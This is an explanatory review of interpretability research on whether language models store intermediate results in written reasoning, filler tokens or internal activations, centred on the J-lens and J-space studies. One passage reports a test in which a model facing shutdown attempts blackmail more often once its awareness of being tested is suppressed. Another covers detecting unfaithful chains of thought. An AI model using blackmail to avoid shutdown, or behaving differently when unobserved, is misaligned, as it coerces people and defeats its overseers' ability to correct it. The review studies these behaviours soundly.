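Edits near the start of the reasoning caused errors more often (33.5%) than edits near the end (22.5%), partly because an early edit leaves more later steps that can go wrong. With nine or more steps remaining, 41.0% of edits led to a wrong answer, compared with 19.7% with one or two remaining.

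The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill follows the pattern less closely. It was less accurate than Gemma on every benchmark, yet altered steps misled it less often on MMLU and BIG-Bench Hard. The researchers attribute this to self-checking learned in training. If they are right, a reasoning model may store a value in its written steps and still detect an error in it.

A wrong answer doesn't prove that the model used the altered value, although words from the edit did reappear more often in the continuations that went wrong. The automatic scoring also overcounted errors on BIG-Bench Hard. In a random sample, two human annotators found an error rate of 24% there, compared with 44% from the automatic labels. They found 15% on MMLU and none on GSM8K, so the order of the benchmarks is the same but the gap is smaller. The annotators did not check continuations from the hard arithmetic task, though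 its whole-number answers are easier to score.

It is also unclear how the models recovered when they did. A model can silently ignore the altered step or explicitly correct it, and the researchers used another language model to tell the two apart. That model labelled between 4% and 89% of the same continuations as silent, depending on how its instructions were worded.

### Do extra tokens help whatever they say?

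Each written token gives the model another forward pass, but the extra passes can't explain the successful edits. Replacing one number with another of the same length adds no forward passes, so if the answer moves from 49 to 55, the content must be responsible. The extra passes could still explain part of the benefit of written steps on easy problems, where altering the content has little effect.

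Researchers test this idea by replacing the written reasoning with *filler tokens*, such as a row of dots or a count from 1 to 50. Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024), in *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, showed that a transformer can learn to use them. They trained a network with 34 million parameters to decide whether a list of digit groups contains three whose digits sum to a multiple of 10 in every position. With two-digit items, 10, 73 and 27 qualify, because 1 + 7 + 2 = 10 and 0 + 3 + 7 = 10. On lists of 12 items, the network scored 66%, close to guessing, when it answered immediately, and 100% when dots came before the answer.

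The dots help because the network can divide the work among them. One layer can add up a different pair of items at each dot, and the next layer can check whether a third item completes the sum. The network then only has to detect at the answer position whether any dot had a match.

The model processes all the filler dots in parallel, which limits what they can do. A transformer with filler stays within TC⁰, so the dots can't replace an arbitrarily long chain in which each step depends on the one before.

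To get the network to use the dots, Pfau and colleagues also had to train it on written solutions that broke the problem into independent pairs. A network trained only on dots did no better than one that answered immediately. When steps in the written solutions depended on earlier ones, the network failed to learn to use the dots in eight of nine runs.

*LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (Sachan, 2023) found that filler tokens did not help GPT-3, GPT-3.5 or Claude 2. Later models can benefit from them. *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (Greenblatt, 2025) reports that filler raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy from 45% to 51% on fairly easy competition problems that it had to answer without written steps.

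Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in some open models without training them to use filler. On small systems of equations, DeepSeek V3 rose from 31% to 61% and Kimi K2 from 18% to 36%. Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model, rose from 31% to 46% with its reasoning switched off. The gains varied a lot by task and model. DeepSeek V3 improved by only three percentage points at recalling two facts and adding them, and Qwen 3 480B did not improve on addition.

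The filler helped only when it came after the question, and an orderly sequence of numbers or letters helped more than a scrambled one. Very long filler made performance worse, so extra forward passes help some recent models only up to a limit.

### Values stored behind the dots

To see what the model does during those passes, Brauer and colleagues applied the logit lens to DeepSeek V3 as it answered questions such as "What is the atomic number of tungsten plus the atomic number of carbon?" The first number was easiest to read at the early dots and the second at later ones. The sum appeared in the last layers, just before the answer. When the model got the answer wrong, both numbers were usually still readable but the sum was missing, which suggests that it had recalled the facts but failed to add them.

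The researchers tested whether the model uses these values by copying them between problems. As a model generates text, it stores what its attention heads can read at each earlier position in the *KV cache* (for "keys and values"). The researchers took two systems of equations with the same arithmetic but different intermediate values, and copied the cache entries for the dots from one to the other, leaving the visible text unchanged.

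Over 409 such pairs, the other problem's answer rose from 236th to 15th place in the model's ranking of next tokens. The model changed its answer in 35% of cases, but it gave the other problem's answer in only 6%. The activations at the dots clearly influence the result, though in most cases they didn't override the rest of the model's computation.

In the two-fact task, the stored numbers also had fairly definite locations. Transplanting activations at only the 12 positions where the first number was easiest to read produced 93% of the effect of transplanting them at all positions. The other 41 had little effect. This is decent evidence for the storage hypothesis. The storage would be entirely in the activations, because the dots themselves contain no numbers.

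Written steps seem to break a computation into separate passes, whereas filler seems to let the usual single-pass computation use more positions. In the equations task, DeepSeek V3 without filler or written steps formed all the intermediate values in one pass at the answer position, with earlier values in lower layers. With dots as filler, the values appeared in the same order but across many positions. With written steps, each value appeared just before the model wrote it. This comparison covers one task and relies on averaged heatmaps.

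### Activations from failed chains of thought

The model's activations at a written 21 may carry more than the number itself. Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026) tested what such activations contain in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*. They gave two models each GSM8K problem twice, once asking for steps and once asking for only the final number. Llama 3.1 8B scored 84.6% with steps and 8.7% without. The researchers then took the activation at one token of the written solution and patched it into the last position of the direct-answer prompt, at the same layer.

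At least one patch led Llama to the right answer on 99.5% of the problems, including all but six of those it had got wrong with written steps. For the second model, Qwen 2.5 7B, the figure was 99.7%.

I don't think these figures show that failed solutions contain the answer, because one success in thousands of attempts is weak evidence. The search covered every token in every second layer, so a 150-token solution in Llama's 32 layers would give roughly 2,400 attempts. In a typical failed solution, about 8% of the patches worked. Most of these successes did depend on the content of the patch. A control replaced patches that had worked with random vectors of the same length, and only 20.7% still led to the right answer.

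Although the model was instructed to give only a number, many patches made it write out its reasoning. It was right 62.5% of the time when it wrote a full solution, but only 10.8% of the time when it gave a number straight away.

In one problem, George has 200 bananas and 45% more pears than bananas, and the task is to find how many fruits he has. In its original solution, Llama calculated 145% of 200 as 29. After a patch from the word "find", it calculated 45% of 200, added the result to 200 to get 290 pears, and reached the correct total of 490. The question was still in the prompt, so the patch may simply have caused the model to solve the problem again.

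The positions where patching worked best also suggest that the activations do not mainly store finished answers. In Llama, patches from verbs succeeded 41.8% of the time, compared with 19.2% for patches from the results of calculations. Patches from the first quarter of the solution did better than those from the last quarter. If the activations mainly stored finished answers, one would expect calculation results and later positions to work better.

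The later part of the solution showed some sign of stored answers. When Mehrafarin and colleagues allowed the model fewer than 25 tokens after the patch, the last quarter of the solution gave the best results. But they had to try at least 50 combinations of position and layer to get these results, because the useful position varied between problems.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning via Sequential Activation Patching*, Dura, Öztürk and Tekir (2026) did a similar experiment with individual attention heads, using Qwen2.5-0.5B and 32 short word problems. For each token of the written solution, they copied the output of one head at a time into the direct-answer run, just after "The answer is". No single head made much difference, but patching a selected set of heads together moved the output substantially towards that of the run with written steps.

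Patching in head activations from the solution to a different problem also helped, though less, while random activations did not. So these heads carry some information specific to the problem and some that is more general, which could be as simple as the expected form of the answer.

Ablating the selected heads while the model wrote its steps cut the number of correct answers from 21 out of 32 to zero. Ablating the same number of random heads left 12 correct, but ablating heads chosen for how strongly they reacted to random noise left only 4, so some of the damage may come from disturbing sensitive parts of the network. Ablating the selected heads also cut the number of correct answers on bare sums such as 14 + 312 from 11 to 3. Dura and colleagues conclude that these heads support several overlapping functions, and the results don't show that any of them is a dedicated store.

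### When the steps misdescribe the computation

A decorative step can still accurately describe what the model did. A model may write 4 + 17 = 21 and also compute 21 internally, which makes the written copy redundant. A step is *unfaithful* if it describes something other than what the model did. In the multiplication by 1000, for example, the product appears to come from the written digits and carries, but the model evidently copied 7967.

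Editing the text can show that an answer doesn't depend on a step, but it can't show what the model computed instead. *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2026) looks inside the network for evidence of two kinds of unfaithful reasoning. In *post-hoc reasoning*, the model has already reached an answer and the steps justify it. In a *spurious chain*, each step sounds sensible but the steps don't properly connect the question to the answer.

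Their method uses *attribution graphs*, diagrams of how features influence each other and the output for one prompt. Tracing a graph for every token of a long solution takes too much memory, so they select a few tokens in each sentence. They prefer tokens where the model was uncertain and a different choice would have changed the rest of the sentence or what came after it.

A small neural network then condenses each sentence's graph into a vector that represents the computation. A second vector, the average of the model's activations over the sentence at layer 15, represents the displayed reasoning. The researchers link the sentences into two networks, one for each kind of vector, and measure the mismatch between the two. Using labelled examples, they train the system to give faithful solutions a low mismatch score and unfaithful ones a high one.

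On solutions by Llama-3.1-8B, the detector was right 69% to 78% of the time, depending on the dataset. A language model that judged the same solutions by their text scored between 53% and 74%. When Shen and colleagues removed the network that encodes the graphs, accuracy fell on all four datasets, so the internal evidence seems to improve detection.

The main weakness is the labels. People judged whether each solution looked unfaithful according to set criteria, but they could not see what the model had computed, so the detector may have learned to predict what looks unfaithful to people more than what is unfaithful. It also transferred poorly between algebra problems and the other subjects. For now, a high score is a reason to look more closely at a solution, but it doesn't identify which step is wrong or what the model did instead.

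### What makes the text a real store

When a later step uses a written "21", its attention heads read the keys and values that the model computed at that position, not the token itself. The token determines what enters the first layer there, and the layers above add information from the earlier text. At a filler dot, all the useful information comes from the earlier text, while at a written 21 much of it can come from the token. Changing the 21 to 24 changes both the token and the activations above it, so if later steps change as a result, the edit shows that the written number matters but not exactly what those steps read.

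After the model has written 21, it may be able to get the value in two ways besides reading the token. It can work it out again from the question, or it can use the activations at the position just before the 21, where it computed the number to write it. Editing the written token affects neither method. The small network that had trained on wrong states used those earlier activations. They may also help ordinary language models ignore altered steps, although none of the experiments on those models tested this.

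In the model that Zhu and colleagues trained, probes could read the leftover copy of the next value at the preceding position only from about layer 20 upwards. Later positions can therefore use that copy only in the few layers above, whereas they can use the written token from the first layer. This may be why models depend less on the J-space when they write out their steps.

The written text is therefore most likely to actually store a value when the remaining steps need that value, the model can't recompute it in a single pass, and the answer has no easy shortcut. Long multiplication meets these conditions, apart from cases such as multiplying by 1000, but (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 probably doesn't meet them for a capable model.

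## Storage in activations without written steps

If Claude Opus 4.5 works through (4 + 17) * 2 + 7 in order without writing any steps, it has to hold 21 and 42 somewhere in its activations. Brauer and colleagues found stored values in DeepSeek V3, but that model could spread its work over dozens of filler dots, while Opus 4.5 has only the question and one forward pass here.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (July 2026), Wes Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic looked for a store of this kind. They worked mostly with Claude Sonnet 4.5 and repeated key tests on the smaller Haiku 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5. The "global workspace" is an idea from neuroscience, in which many specialised brain processes share a small channel that all of them can read. A language model could do something similar by storing an intermediate result once, in a common format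 that any later computation can use.

Anthropic also asked outside experts to respond and published their replies as *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). One is by Neel Nanda, who leads the language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind and tried to replicate the results on a different model.

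### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens gives mostly noise in earlier layers because those layers represent the same concepts in different directions from the last layer. The *Jacobian lens*, or J-lens, corrects for this by measuring how each layer's directions relate to those of the last layer.

A change to the activation at one layer and position passes through the remaining layers and shifts the final activations at that position and later ones. When the change is very small, the shift is proportional to it, and a matrix of derivatives called the *Jacobian* gives the proportions. Each entry is the change in one number of the final activation per unit of change in one number of the earlier activation.

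A Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects whatever the model is doing with a concept in that prompt. To isolate the general tendency, Gurnee and colleagues take an average:

J = average of ∂(final activation at position t′) / ∂(this layer's activation at position t)

The average covers all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 passages of ordinary text. It gives one matrix per layer. To read an activation h, they multiply it by J and then apply the model's own last steps:

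readout = softmax(W · norm(Jh))

Here norm is the model's final rescaling and W is the unembedding matrix. The output is a ranked list of the tokens that this activation would, on average, make the model more likely to produce, next or later. If J is the identity matrix, the formula becomes the logit lens.

The J-lens includes later tokens because a lens based only on the next token can easily miss information the model has retrieved. Nanda explains that when a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up that he played basketball, even though "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. In Anthropic's own comparisons, versions of the J-lens restricted to a single position were only a little better than the logit lens.

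Researchers can also train a lens to predict the model's output from each layer. This *tuned lens* predicts the next token better than the J-lens does, but it tends to skip the intermediate steps. On one question that leads through Mars to the answer "red", the tuned lens showed "red" from layer 38 onwards, while the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red". (Layer numbers in this section run from 0 to 100, as percentages of the network's depth.)

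### The J-space

The J-lens supplies one direction per token in the vocabulary. A model has more tokens than its activations have dimensions, so with enough of these *lens vectors* one can typically build any activation at all. To pick out something narrower, Gurnee and colleagues allow only a few vectors at a time, usually no more than 25, and only positive amounts of each:

activation = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₖvₖ + remainder

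The v's are lens vectors and the a's are nonnegative. The *J-space* is the set of activations that such a sum can produce exactly. For any other activation, the closest such sum is its *J-space component*. The equation resembles that of a sparse autoencoder, but the directions are computed from the model's derivatives, and each already corresponds to a word.

The J-space component is a small part of what the model represents. In the middle layers, about 25 lens vectors are typically active above chance, and together they account for at most 10% of the variance in the activations. Lens vectors carry little meaning before about layer 38, and after about layer 92 they mostly show the next token.

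Twenty-five active vectors represent fewer than 25 separate items. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words so far appeared among the top 25 vectors across all layers, and only one or two at any single layer. When it read a list of animals, nearly all 80 animal words appeared after the first few, including animals it had not reached yet. The model seems to represent the category through its members. When the list changed to colours, the animals disappeared within a few words.

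Calculation takes up more capacity than holding a concept. The researchers asked the model to copy a sentence while concentrating on a topic and silently working out 3² − 2. The topic and the computed answer appeared at the same token only 9% of the time, compared with 29% in a control, whereas two topics shared tokens about as often as expected by chance. The answer reached the top five somewhere in the copied sentence in 72% of trials, compared with 95% when the model had no topic to concentrate on.

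### Following 21 and 42 through the layers

Gurnee and colleagues traced the running example by giving Opus 4.5 the prompt "calc: ( 4 + 17 ) * 2 + 7 =" and applying the lens at the last token. The intermediate results, 21 and 42, and the answer, 49, were absent for roughly the first third of the network. All three then rose in the ranking together until about layer 71, where 21 reached first place. Thener result, 42, reached first place about eight layers later, and 49 did so only in the final layers.

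The researchers then tested whether the model uses these values, with a patching method that doesn't involve the lens. They averaged the activations over many prompts where the first result was 21, and over others where it was another number. Adding the difference between the two averages to the activation around layer 71 changed the answer accordingly, while adding it earlier or later had no effect. The same procedure worked for 42 around layer 79, and for 49 only in the last few layers. Nanda considers the agreement between the two methods important support, because it rules out many ways the lens could have been misleading.

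The model stores the 21 in its activations only briefly. Once it has doubled the 21, changing that stored value no longer has any effect, whereas a written 21 stays available for the rest of the solution.

The researchers' main tool for testing causes is the *coordinate swap*. It measures how much of an activation h lies along two lens vectors, exchanges the two amounts, and leaves everything at right angles to both vectors unchanged. With c for the pair of amounts, V for the pair of vectors and σ for the exchange:

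new h = h + V(σ(c) − c)

Suppose the amount of "21" is 3.0 and the amount of "63" is 0.2 (invented values). The swap subtracts 2.8 times the "21" vector and adds 2.8 times the "63" vector. The experimenter makes this swap at every token position over a range of layers and lets the forward pass continue.

The table gives the results on Sonnet 4.5 for the same sum.

| Swap | Answer it implies | Result |
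|---|---|---|
| 21 → 63 | 63 * 2 + 7 = 133 | became the top prediction |
| 42 → 63 | 63 + 7 = 70 | became the top prediction |
| "doubled" → "tripled" | 21 * 3 + 7 = 70 | became the top prediction |
| 4 or 17 → another number | depends on the number | almost no effect |
| 7 → another number | depends on the number | more likely, but 49 stayed on top |

In the first two rows, the same number leads to different answers depending on which value it replaces. This would not happen if the swaps only pushed the model towards saying "63". A swap has the most effect in the layers where the old value is strongly active, so the new 63 presumably takes that value's place in the sequence. Depth seems to identify each value, as a variable's name does in a program.

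The third row shows that the J-space can also hold an operation. The model had apparently merged "times" and "2" into "doubled", and the number 2 never appeared separately. But the first addition seems to happen elsewhere, since 21 appears in the J-space already computed and swapping the 4 or the 17 makes almost no difference. In an attribution graph that the researchers drew from the lens vectors, most of the influence on the answer went through the remainder, which those vectors don't capture, so the named values are only part of the computation.

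### Two-step questions

For the factual prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, and swapping it for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. Across 50 such prompts, with replacements drawn at random from the same category, the swap produced the intended answer in 54% of trials on Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

Nanda considers a less interesting explanation for results like these, using a question about the capital of the country that makes champagne. The direction for "Paris" may be close to the sum of the "France" direction and a general "capital city" direction. The model could then combine "something French" with "a capital city" without first identifying the country, and swapping France for another country would directly change the answer.

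If that were so, swapping the countries and swapping the capitals should start to work at about the same depth. But in Claude, swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer. Nanda finds this fairly convincing for Claude, although some of the questions Nanda's team tried on another model did fit the simpler explanation.

Gurnee and colleagues next tested whether the J-space matters more than the rest of the activation. For 90 two-step questions, they found a direction for the intermediate concept without using the lens, by averaging activations over different prompts that implied it. They split each direction into a J-space component, which held only 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder, then swapped concepts along each part separately.

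- Swapping the J-space component produced the intended answer in 61% of trials, about the same as swapping the lens vectors themselves (60%).
- Swapping the remainder did so in 28%.
- Swapping the remainder while *clamping* the J-space, so that the relevant J-space amounts stayed at their original values, did so in only 6%.

The clamped condition shows that the remainder has some influence, but mostly because later layers use it to write the concept into the J-space. For these questions, the second step seems to get its input from the J-space, and the concept's much larger representation elsewhere can't substitute for it.

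The same split appears when the model reports a choice. Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet to think of an item from a category, such as sports, and then name it. When they swapped the J-space components, the replacement was among the model's five most likely answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% when they swapped the remainders.

### Plans and decisions

Besides facts and numbers, the J-space can hold a choice about what to do. In one experiment, the prompt described a series of choices between A and B, ending in A, and said that the last outcome had made the model happy or sad. The model had to repeat its last choice or switch, replying with a single letter. The prompt mentioned both options, but by its end the lens mainly showed words for the appropriate one. Swapping the "repeat" and "switch" contents between the happy and sad prompts reversed the answer in both directions.

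A plan can also affect words that come before the planned one. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night," Sonnet continued "Prepared to face the coming fight." The lens already showed "fight" at the start of the second line. When the researchers swapped it for "light", the line ended in "morning light", so the model had changed the preceding word to suit the new rhyme.

These are small instances of control flow, in which a stored decision guides later output. Nanda and two colleagues found another possible case in Qwen 3.6 27B, an open model whose vocabulary has single tokens for Chinese phrases such as "what does this mean". These tokens appeared in the readout after ambiguous text, for instance at the end of a line that might be verse, and "song" or "poem" appeared shortly afterwards. Steering against the Chinese tokens made the model less likely to recognise puns and continue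 rhymes. But removing them had little effect, and steering at any single position didn't work, so they may be a sign of confusion more than an instruction to resolve it.

Experiments in which the model writes a long response are harder to interpret. In one test, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant that discovers an executive's affair and learns that the same executive plans to shut it down. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading. When Gurnee and colleagues removed the directions for such words, the share of responses in which the model said it was in a test fell from 71% to 3%, and the number with a blackmail attempt rose from 0 to 13 of 180. Nanda points out that blackmail may have increased partly because the written text changed, since a model that has just written "this is a test" is likely to behave differently afterwards.

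Training can also change the contents of the J-space. The researchers trained Haiku 4.5 to give principled answers if someone interrupted a task and asked it to reflect. In later tests without interruptions, its score on a measure of dishonesty fell from 0.25 to 0.07, and concepts such as "ethical" and "honestly" became more active. Removing the directions for those concepts raised the score to 0.22. On a second test of deception, removing them undid only part of the improvement. Nanda doesn't see the result as much evidence for a shared store, since other accounts of how models work could have led to the same training method.

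### One value with many readers

A store is more useful if different computations can read the same entry. The France-to-China experiment tested this. The swap worked in 76 of 192 trials overall, but success varied widely by category. It worked in 42 of 48 trials with countries, less often with months, rarely with animals, and in none of 48 with number words. It tended to fail when the original concept was only weakly present in the J-space, and the model then usually gave the answer for the original concept.

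There is good evidence that Claude uses the same representation of a country to answer different kinds of question. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) argues that if Claude kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit should change at most one kind of answer. Instead, one edit changed the answers about capital, language, continent and currency together. France was in the prompt, though, so this experiment tested a concept the model had read. The two-step questions are better evidence for concepts it worked out itself.

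Gurnee and colleagues offer two explanations for the number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or it may represent them in directions that don't match the lens vectors for their tokens. The arithmetic example fits the first explanation somewhat better. Swapping the 4 or the 17, which were in the prompt, had almost no effect, while swapping the computed 21 or 42 changed the answer. However, swapping the 7, which was also in the prompt, had a partial effect, and this is only one example.

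The model's weights also favour the J-space. In the middle layers, feed-forward layers amplify lens vectors up to about ten times as strongly as random directions, but they don't amplify the output directions of individual neurons in this way. A small group of attention heads also copies lens vectors from one position to another unusually well, without mixing them up.

Disabling the top 1% of these heads disturbed the J-space much more than the output. In the worst-affected layers, 67% of the top 25 lens tokens stayed in the top 25, compared with 86% after disabling random heads. The most likely next token changed at 5% of positions, compared with 2% for random heads. But when the researchers injected a concept while the model was reading and later asked what it had noticed, disabling the heads cut the rate of correct reports from 54% to 9%.

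### Values that stay outside the J-space

A model may keep the same fact in more than one form. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet passages in a recognisable language, such as Spanish, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then answered "French" when asked to name the language, and named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and noticed a French sentence inserted into the Spanish text. *J-Space*, an outside explanation of the research, describes this as two routes for using the same fact, only one of which the swap disrupts.

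A similar test used line length. To break lines correctly, a model has to keep track of how many characters it has written. When Sonnet continued a passage with fixed-width lines, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readout, and changing any count in the forties to one in the sixties did not affect where the model broke the line. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and the same change moved the answer from 46 to 65. When they asked only for the number's first letter, the change moved the answer from F to S.

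So the model also stores information outside the J-space. It holds the character count in some other form throughout and brings it into the J-space when a question requires it. Gurnee and colleagues haven't identified the mechanism that does this. They suggest that the model uses the J-space when it must pass a value to whichever operation the context requires, and that well-practised operations bypass it. They acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will need it.

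The same concept can also have different roles at different depths. The model was given a sentence that implied France without naming it, and was told to name either that country or a different one. Removing the "France" vector in the early part of the J-space's range barely affected the model's answers when it was supposed to name France, but made it about five times as likely to say "France" when it was supposed to avoid it. Removing the vector in later layers made "France" less likely under both instructions. The vector apparently lets the model avoid the word in the earlier layers and helps produce it in the later ones.

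### What happens when the J-space is removed

Swaps test one concept at a time. To test how much the model depends on the J-space in general, Gurnee and colleagues removed the ten most active lens vectors at every position. They spared vectors for words among the model's ten most likely next tokens, to disrupt its internal reasoning without just preventing it from outputting the answer. They repeated this over three ranges of layers, which they called light, medium and heavy ablation.

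Heavy ablation reduced accuracy on two-step questions from nearly perfect to nearly zero. On ordinary text, most of the model's predictions changed much less. The battery of 14 tasks also divided fairly clearly:

| Little or no effect, even with heavy ablation | Performance well below that of an intact Haiku 4.5 |
|---|---|
| multiple-choice knowledge questions | two-step reasoning |
| finding an answer in a passage | recalling trivia without options |
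| judging sentiment | completing analogies |
| judging whether a sentence is grammatical | decoding a simple cipher |
| picking the odd one out | translating, summarising and writing sonnets |

The result most relevant to chain of thought comes from the GSM8K word problems, where ablation hurt Sonnet much less when it wrote out its steps than when it answered the same problems directly. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that writing puts intermediate results in the text, so the model doesn't have to hold them in the J-space. To answer the running example directly, the model has to hold the 21 internally until it can double it, whereas in a written solution it only has to produce the token "21".

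The design of the ablation may account for some of the difference. The procedure leaves the model's most likely next tokens in place, so it doesn't remove "21" just before the model writes it, but it can remove "21" in a direct answer, where that token isn't a likely next one. Written steps also make each part of the problem simpler, and the arithmetic example suggests that a single addition may not need the J-space at all. Both points are compatible with the researchers' conclusion, but they make it harder to tell how much of the benefit comes from storage.

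Ablation has also provided early evidence about storage over longer stretches of text. At the suggestion of the neuroscientists Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, the Anthropic team tested sequences whose last word depended on the first. For example, a sequence beginning with "violin" always ended with "river". Dehaene and Naccache report that, in preliminary results, removing the J-space made the last word harder to predict when other words separated the two, but not when they were adjacent.

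### Concepts that the lens cannot name

The J-lens has one vector per token, so it can't directly identify a concept that takes several tokens to write. In the blackmail scenario, it showed "black" where the model was evidently representing "blackmail". Numbers are a particular problem because many models split them into separate digits. Nanda observes that an intermediate value of 22 would then have no lens vector, even if the model had a direction for it.

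Gurnee and colleagues propose a partial remedy, the *template lens*. For each word in a chosen list, they have Claude write passages that lead up to that word, average the model's activations at the end of those passages, and find the direction that best separates this average from those of other words. On two-step questions, the original lens became much less accurate as the intermediate concept grew from one token to four, while the template lens stayed about as accurate. When they used it to swap "Tchaikovsky" for "Beethoven", the model's answer for the nationality of the composer of *Swan Lake* changed from Russian to German. But the template lens sometimes shows the final answer instead of the intermediate concept, as the tuned lens does, and its vocabulary has to be fixed in advance.

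A list of words also leaves out how concepts relate. If the readout contains "spider", "legs" and "eight", it doesn't show which is the subject and which is the answer. The arithmetic swaps suggest that the network keeps track of such roles, since 63 had a different effect in place of 21 than in place of 42. At some positions, the researchers can't make sense of the top words.

### Results on other models

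Working outside Anthropic, Nanda and two colleagues fitted a J-lens for Qwen 3.6 27B using only 25 passages. They replicated Anthropic's results on questions in other languages and on text with typos. Swaps had a weak but positive effect on what the model reported, and instructions to hold a concept in mind worked moderately well. The middle layers formed a distinguishable band, though its boundaries were less clear than in Claude.

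The tests closest to multi-step reasoning did worse. On two-step factual questions, swapping the answer always worked better than swapping the intermediate concept, as one would expect if the model never took the first step separately. Nanda thinks the questions may have been too easy because they used closely related pairs such as France and Paris. The arithmetic and poetry experiments failed to replicate, possibly because of errors in the experiments or because Qwen is a weaker model. If Qwen splits numbers into digits, that could also have hidden the intermediate values.

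Nanda still accepts the central claim that models have a working memory for some intermediate values, partly because there are good reasons to expect one. If many parts of a network can produce the concept "basketball" and many others can use it, representing it with a consistent direction means each pair doesn't need its own format. Nanda is less sure about the finer details of the J-space and suspects some won't carry over to other models.

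*J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* reports a negative result on a much older and smaller model. Gurnee and colleagues don't know how the J-space changes with model size, so a failure on GPT-2 is weak evidence about large models, but it does count against assuming that every transformer must have a J-space. More tests should be possible soon because *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* provides ready-made lenses for open Qwen and Gemma models with up to 122 billion parameters. For now, the detailed evidence that 21 and 42 are successive stored values comes only from Claude.

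### A shared format without dedicated parts

The workspace, or J-space, consists of directions through the same units that carry everything else in the network and has no neurons of its own, as Dehaene and Naccache emphasise. Their theory of the brain predicts special workspace neurons with long-range connections, and they found nothing equivalent here. They don't think this affects what the workspace does, because a network can represent many concepts in the same units with little interference as long as only a few are active at once.

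For the modular account, this means that researchers can locate the store only as a direction and a range of layers where changing the activation changes the result. They can't point to a set of neurons that stores the 21 and does nothing else. The attention heads that copy J-space contents are closer to dedicated components, but they move values between positions and don't hold them.

Global workspace theory also assumes that the processes around the workspace are *encapsulated* modules, which work largely independently of one another. Gurnee and colleagues say they have no evidence of this in Claude. In another commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues suggest that the rest of the network may instead consist of many circuits that vary widely in complexity and overlap to different degrees. Such circuits could all read the 21 from a shared format even if none of them were a separate "multiplier".

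## Attention heads that pass results between steps

Whether the model keeps the 21 in its activations or in the text, attention heads have to carry it to the position where the next step uses it, because only they move information between token positions. A head also determines which earlier position it copies from, so fetching a result involves a little control.

### How a head fetches a fact

Hong, Dikkala and colleagues (2024) gave language models short logic problems in *A Implies B*. In one, the rules are "A or B implies C" and "D implies E". The facts are that A is true, B is false and D is true, and the question is whether C is true.

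A correct proof begins "A is true". To write that A, the model must first find the rule whose conclusion is C, then find a condition of that rule that is true.

A head multiplies the residual stream at each position by three learned matrices, which gives three shorter vectors. The *query*, taken from the current position, encodes what to match. The *key*, taken from an earlier position, encodes what that position can match. The *value* is the content that the head copies if the match is good. For a query q, keys k₁, k₂, … and values v₁, v₂, …, the head computes

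weights = softmax(q·k₁/√d, q·k₂/√d, …)

output = W(weight₁v₁ + weight₂v₂ + …)

where d is the length of the query and W is a fourth learned matrix, which converts the result back into the format of the residual stream.

Suppose the current position is the C in the question, and the query there encodes "a rule that ends in C". To use invented numbers, the key at the C in the first rule might score 4 and the key at the E in the second rule 1. If these were the only two candidates, the first would get a weight of e⁴/(e⁴ + e¹), or about 95%, and the head would copy almost entirely from the first rule. The value at the C in that rule can hold more than the letter, because earlier layers may already have copied "A or B" to that position. A head in a later layer can then use "A or B" in its own query to find "A is true".

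A head could fetch a written 21 in the same way, with a query that matches the latest result and a value that holds the number. Experimenters can also patch the query, key and value separately. If only the value matters, the edit changes the content the head copies but not the position it copies from. If the query matters, the edit has changed that position.

### From question to rule to fact

Hong and colleagues analysed Mistral-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Gemma-2-27B just before the models wrote the first token of the proof, so the work concerns answers given without written steps, although the models go on to write a short proof. The researchers changed the question from C to E, which changes the correct first token from A to D, and patched one head at a time to see which heads moved the model towards the other answer.

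In Gemma-2-9B, this picked out 13 heads in four groups. The table gives one head from each group, with its average share of attention.

| Group | Example | Attends mainly to | What mattered when patched |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-locating | layer 19, head 11 | the C that ends the right rule (over 85%) | query |
| Rule-moving | layer 23, head 6 | the C in the question (about 50%) | value |
| Fact-processing | layer 26, head 12 | the sentence "A is true" (about 60%) | query |
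| Decision | layer 30, head 9 | the letter A in that sentence (about 80%) | query |

The rule-locating head brings the rule to the C in the question. The rule-moving head carries it to the last position of the prompt, where the answer will start. There the fact-processing heads find the relevant fact, and the decision heads select the letter to write.

To test whether the first group, the rule-locating heads, finds the rule by its key, the researchers swapped the order of the two rules, which leaves the answer unchanged. They then patched only the keys from the swapped prompt into the original run, which should send these heads to the wrong place. Consistent with this, patching their keys had the largest effect on the answer.

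The researchers also tested whether the 13 heads are enough. They let those heads run normally from the question onwards and froze all other heads at their activations for the changed question. On a scale where 1 is the model's normal preference for the right answer and −1 is an equally strong preference for the other answer, the 13 heads scored 0.94. Leaving out one group at a time lowered the score to −0.97 for the rule-locating heads, −1.11 for the decision heads, −0.40 for the rule-moving heads and 0.17 for the fact-processing heads.

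This separation of roles is about as clear as any found in a pretrained model of this size. But the two prompts differed only in the question, so the comparison would miss any head that does the same work for both questions.

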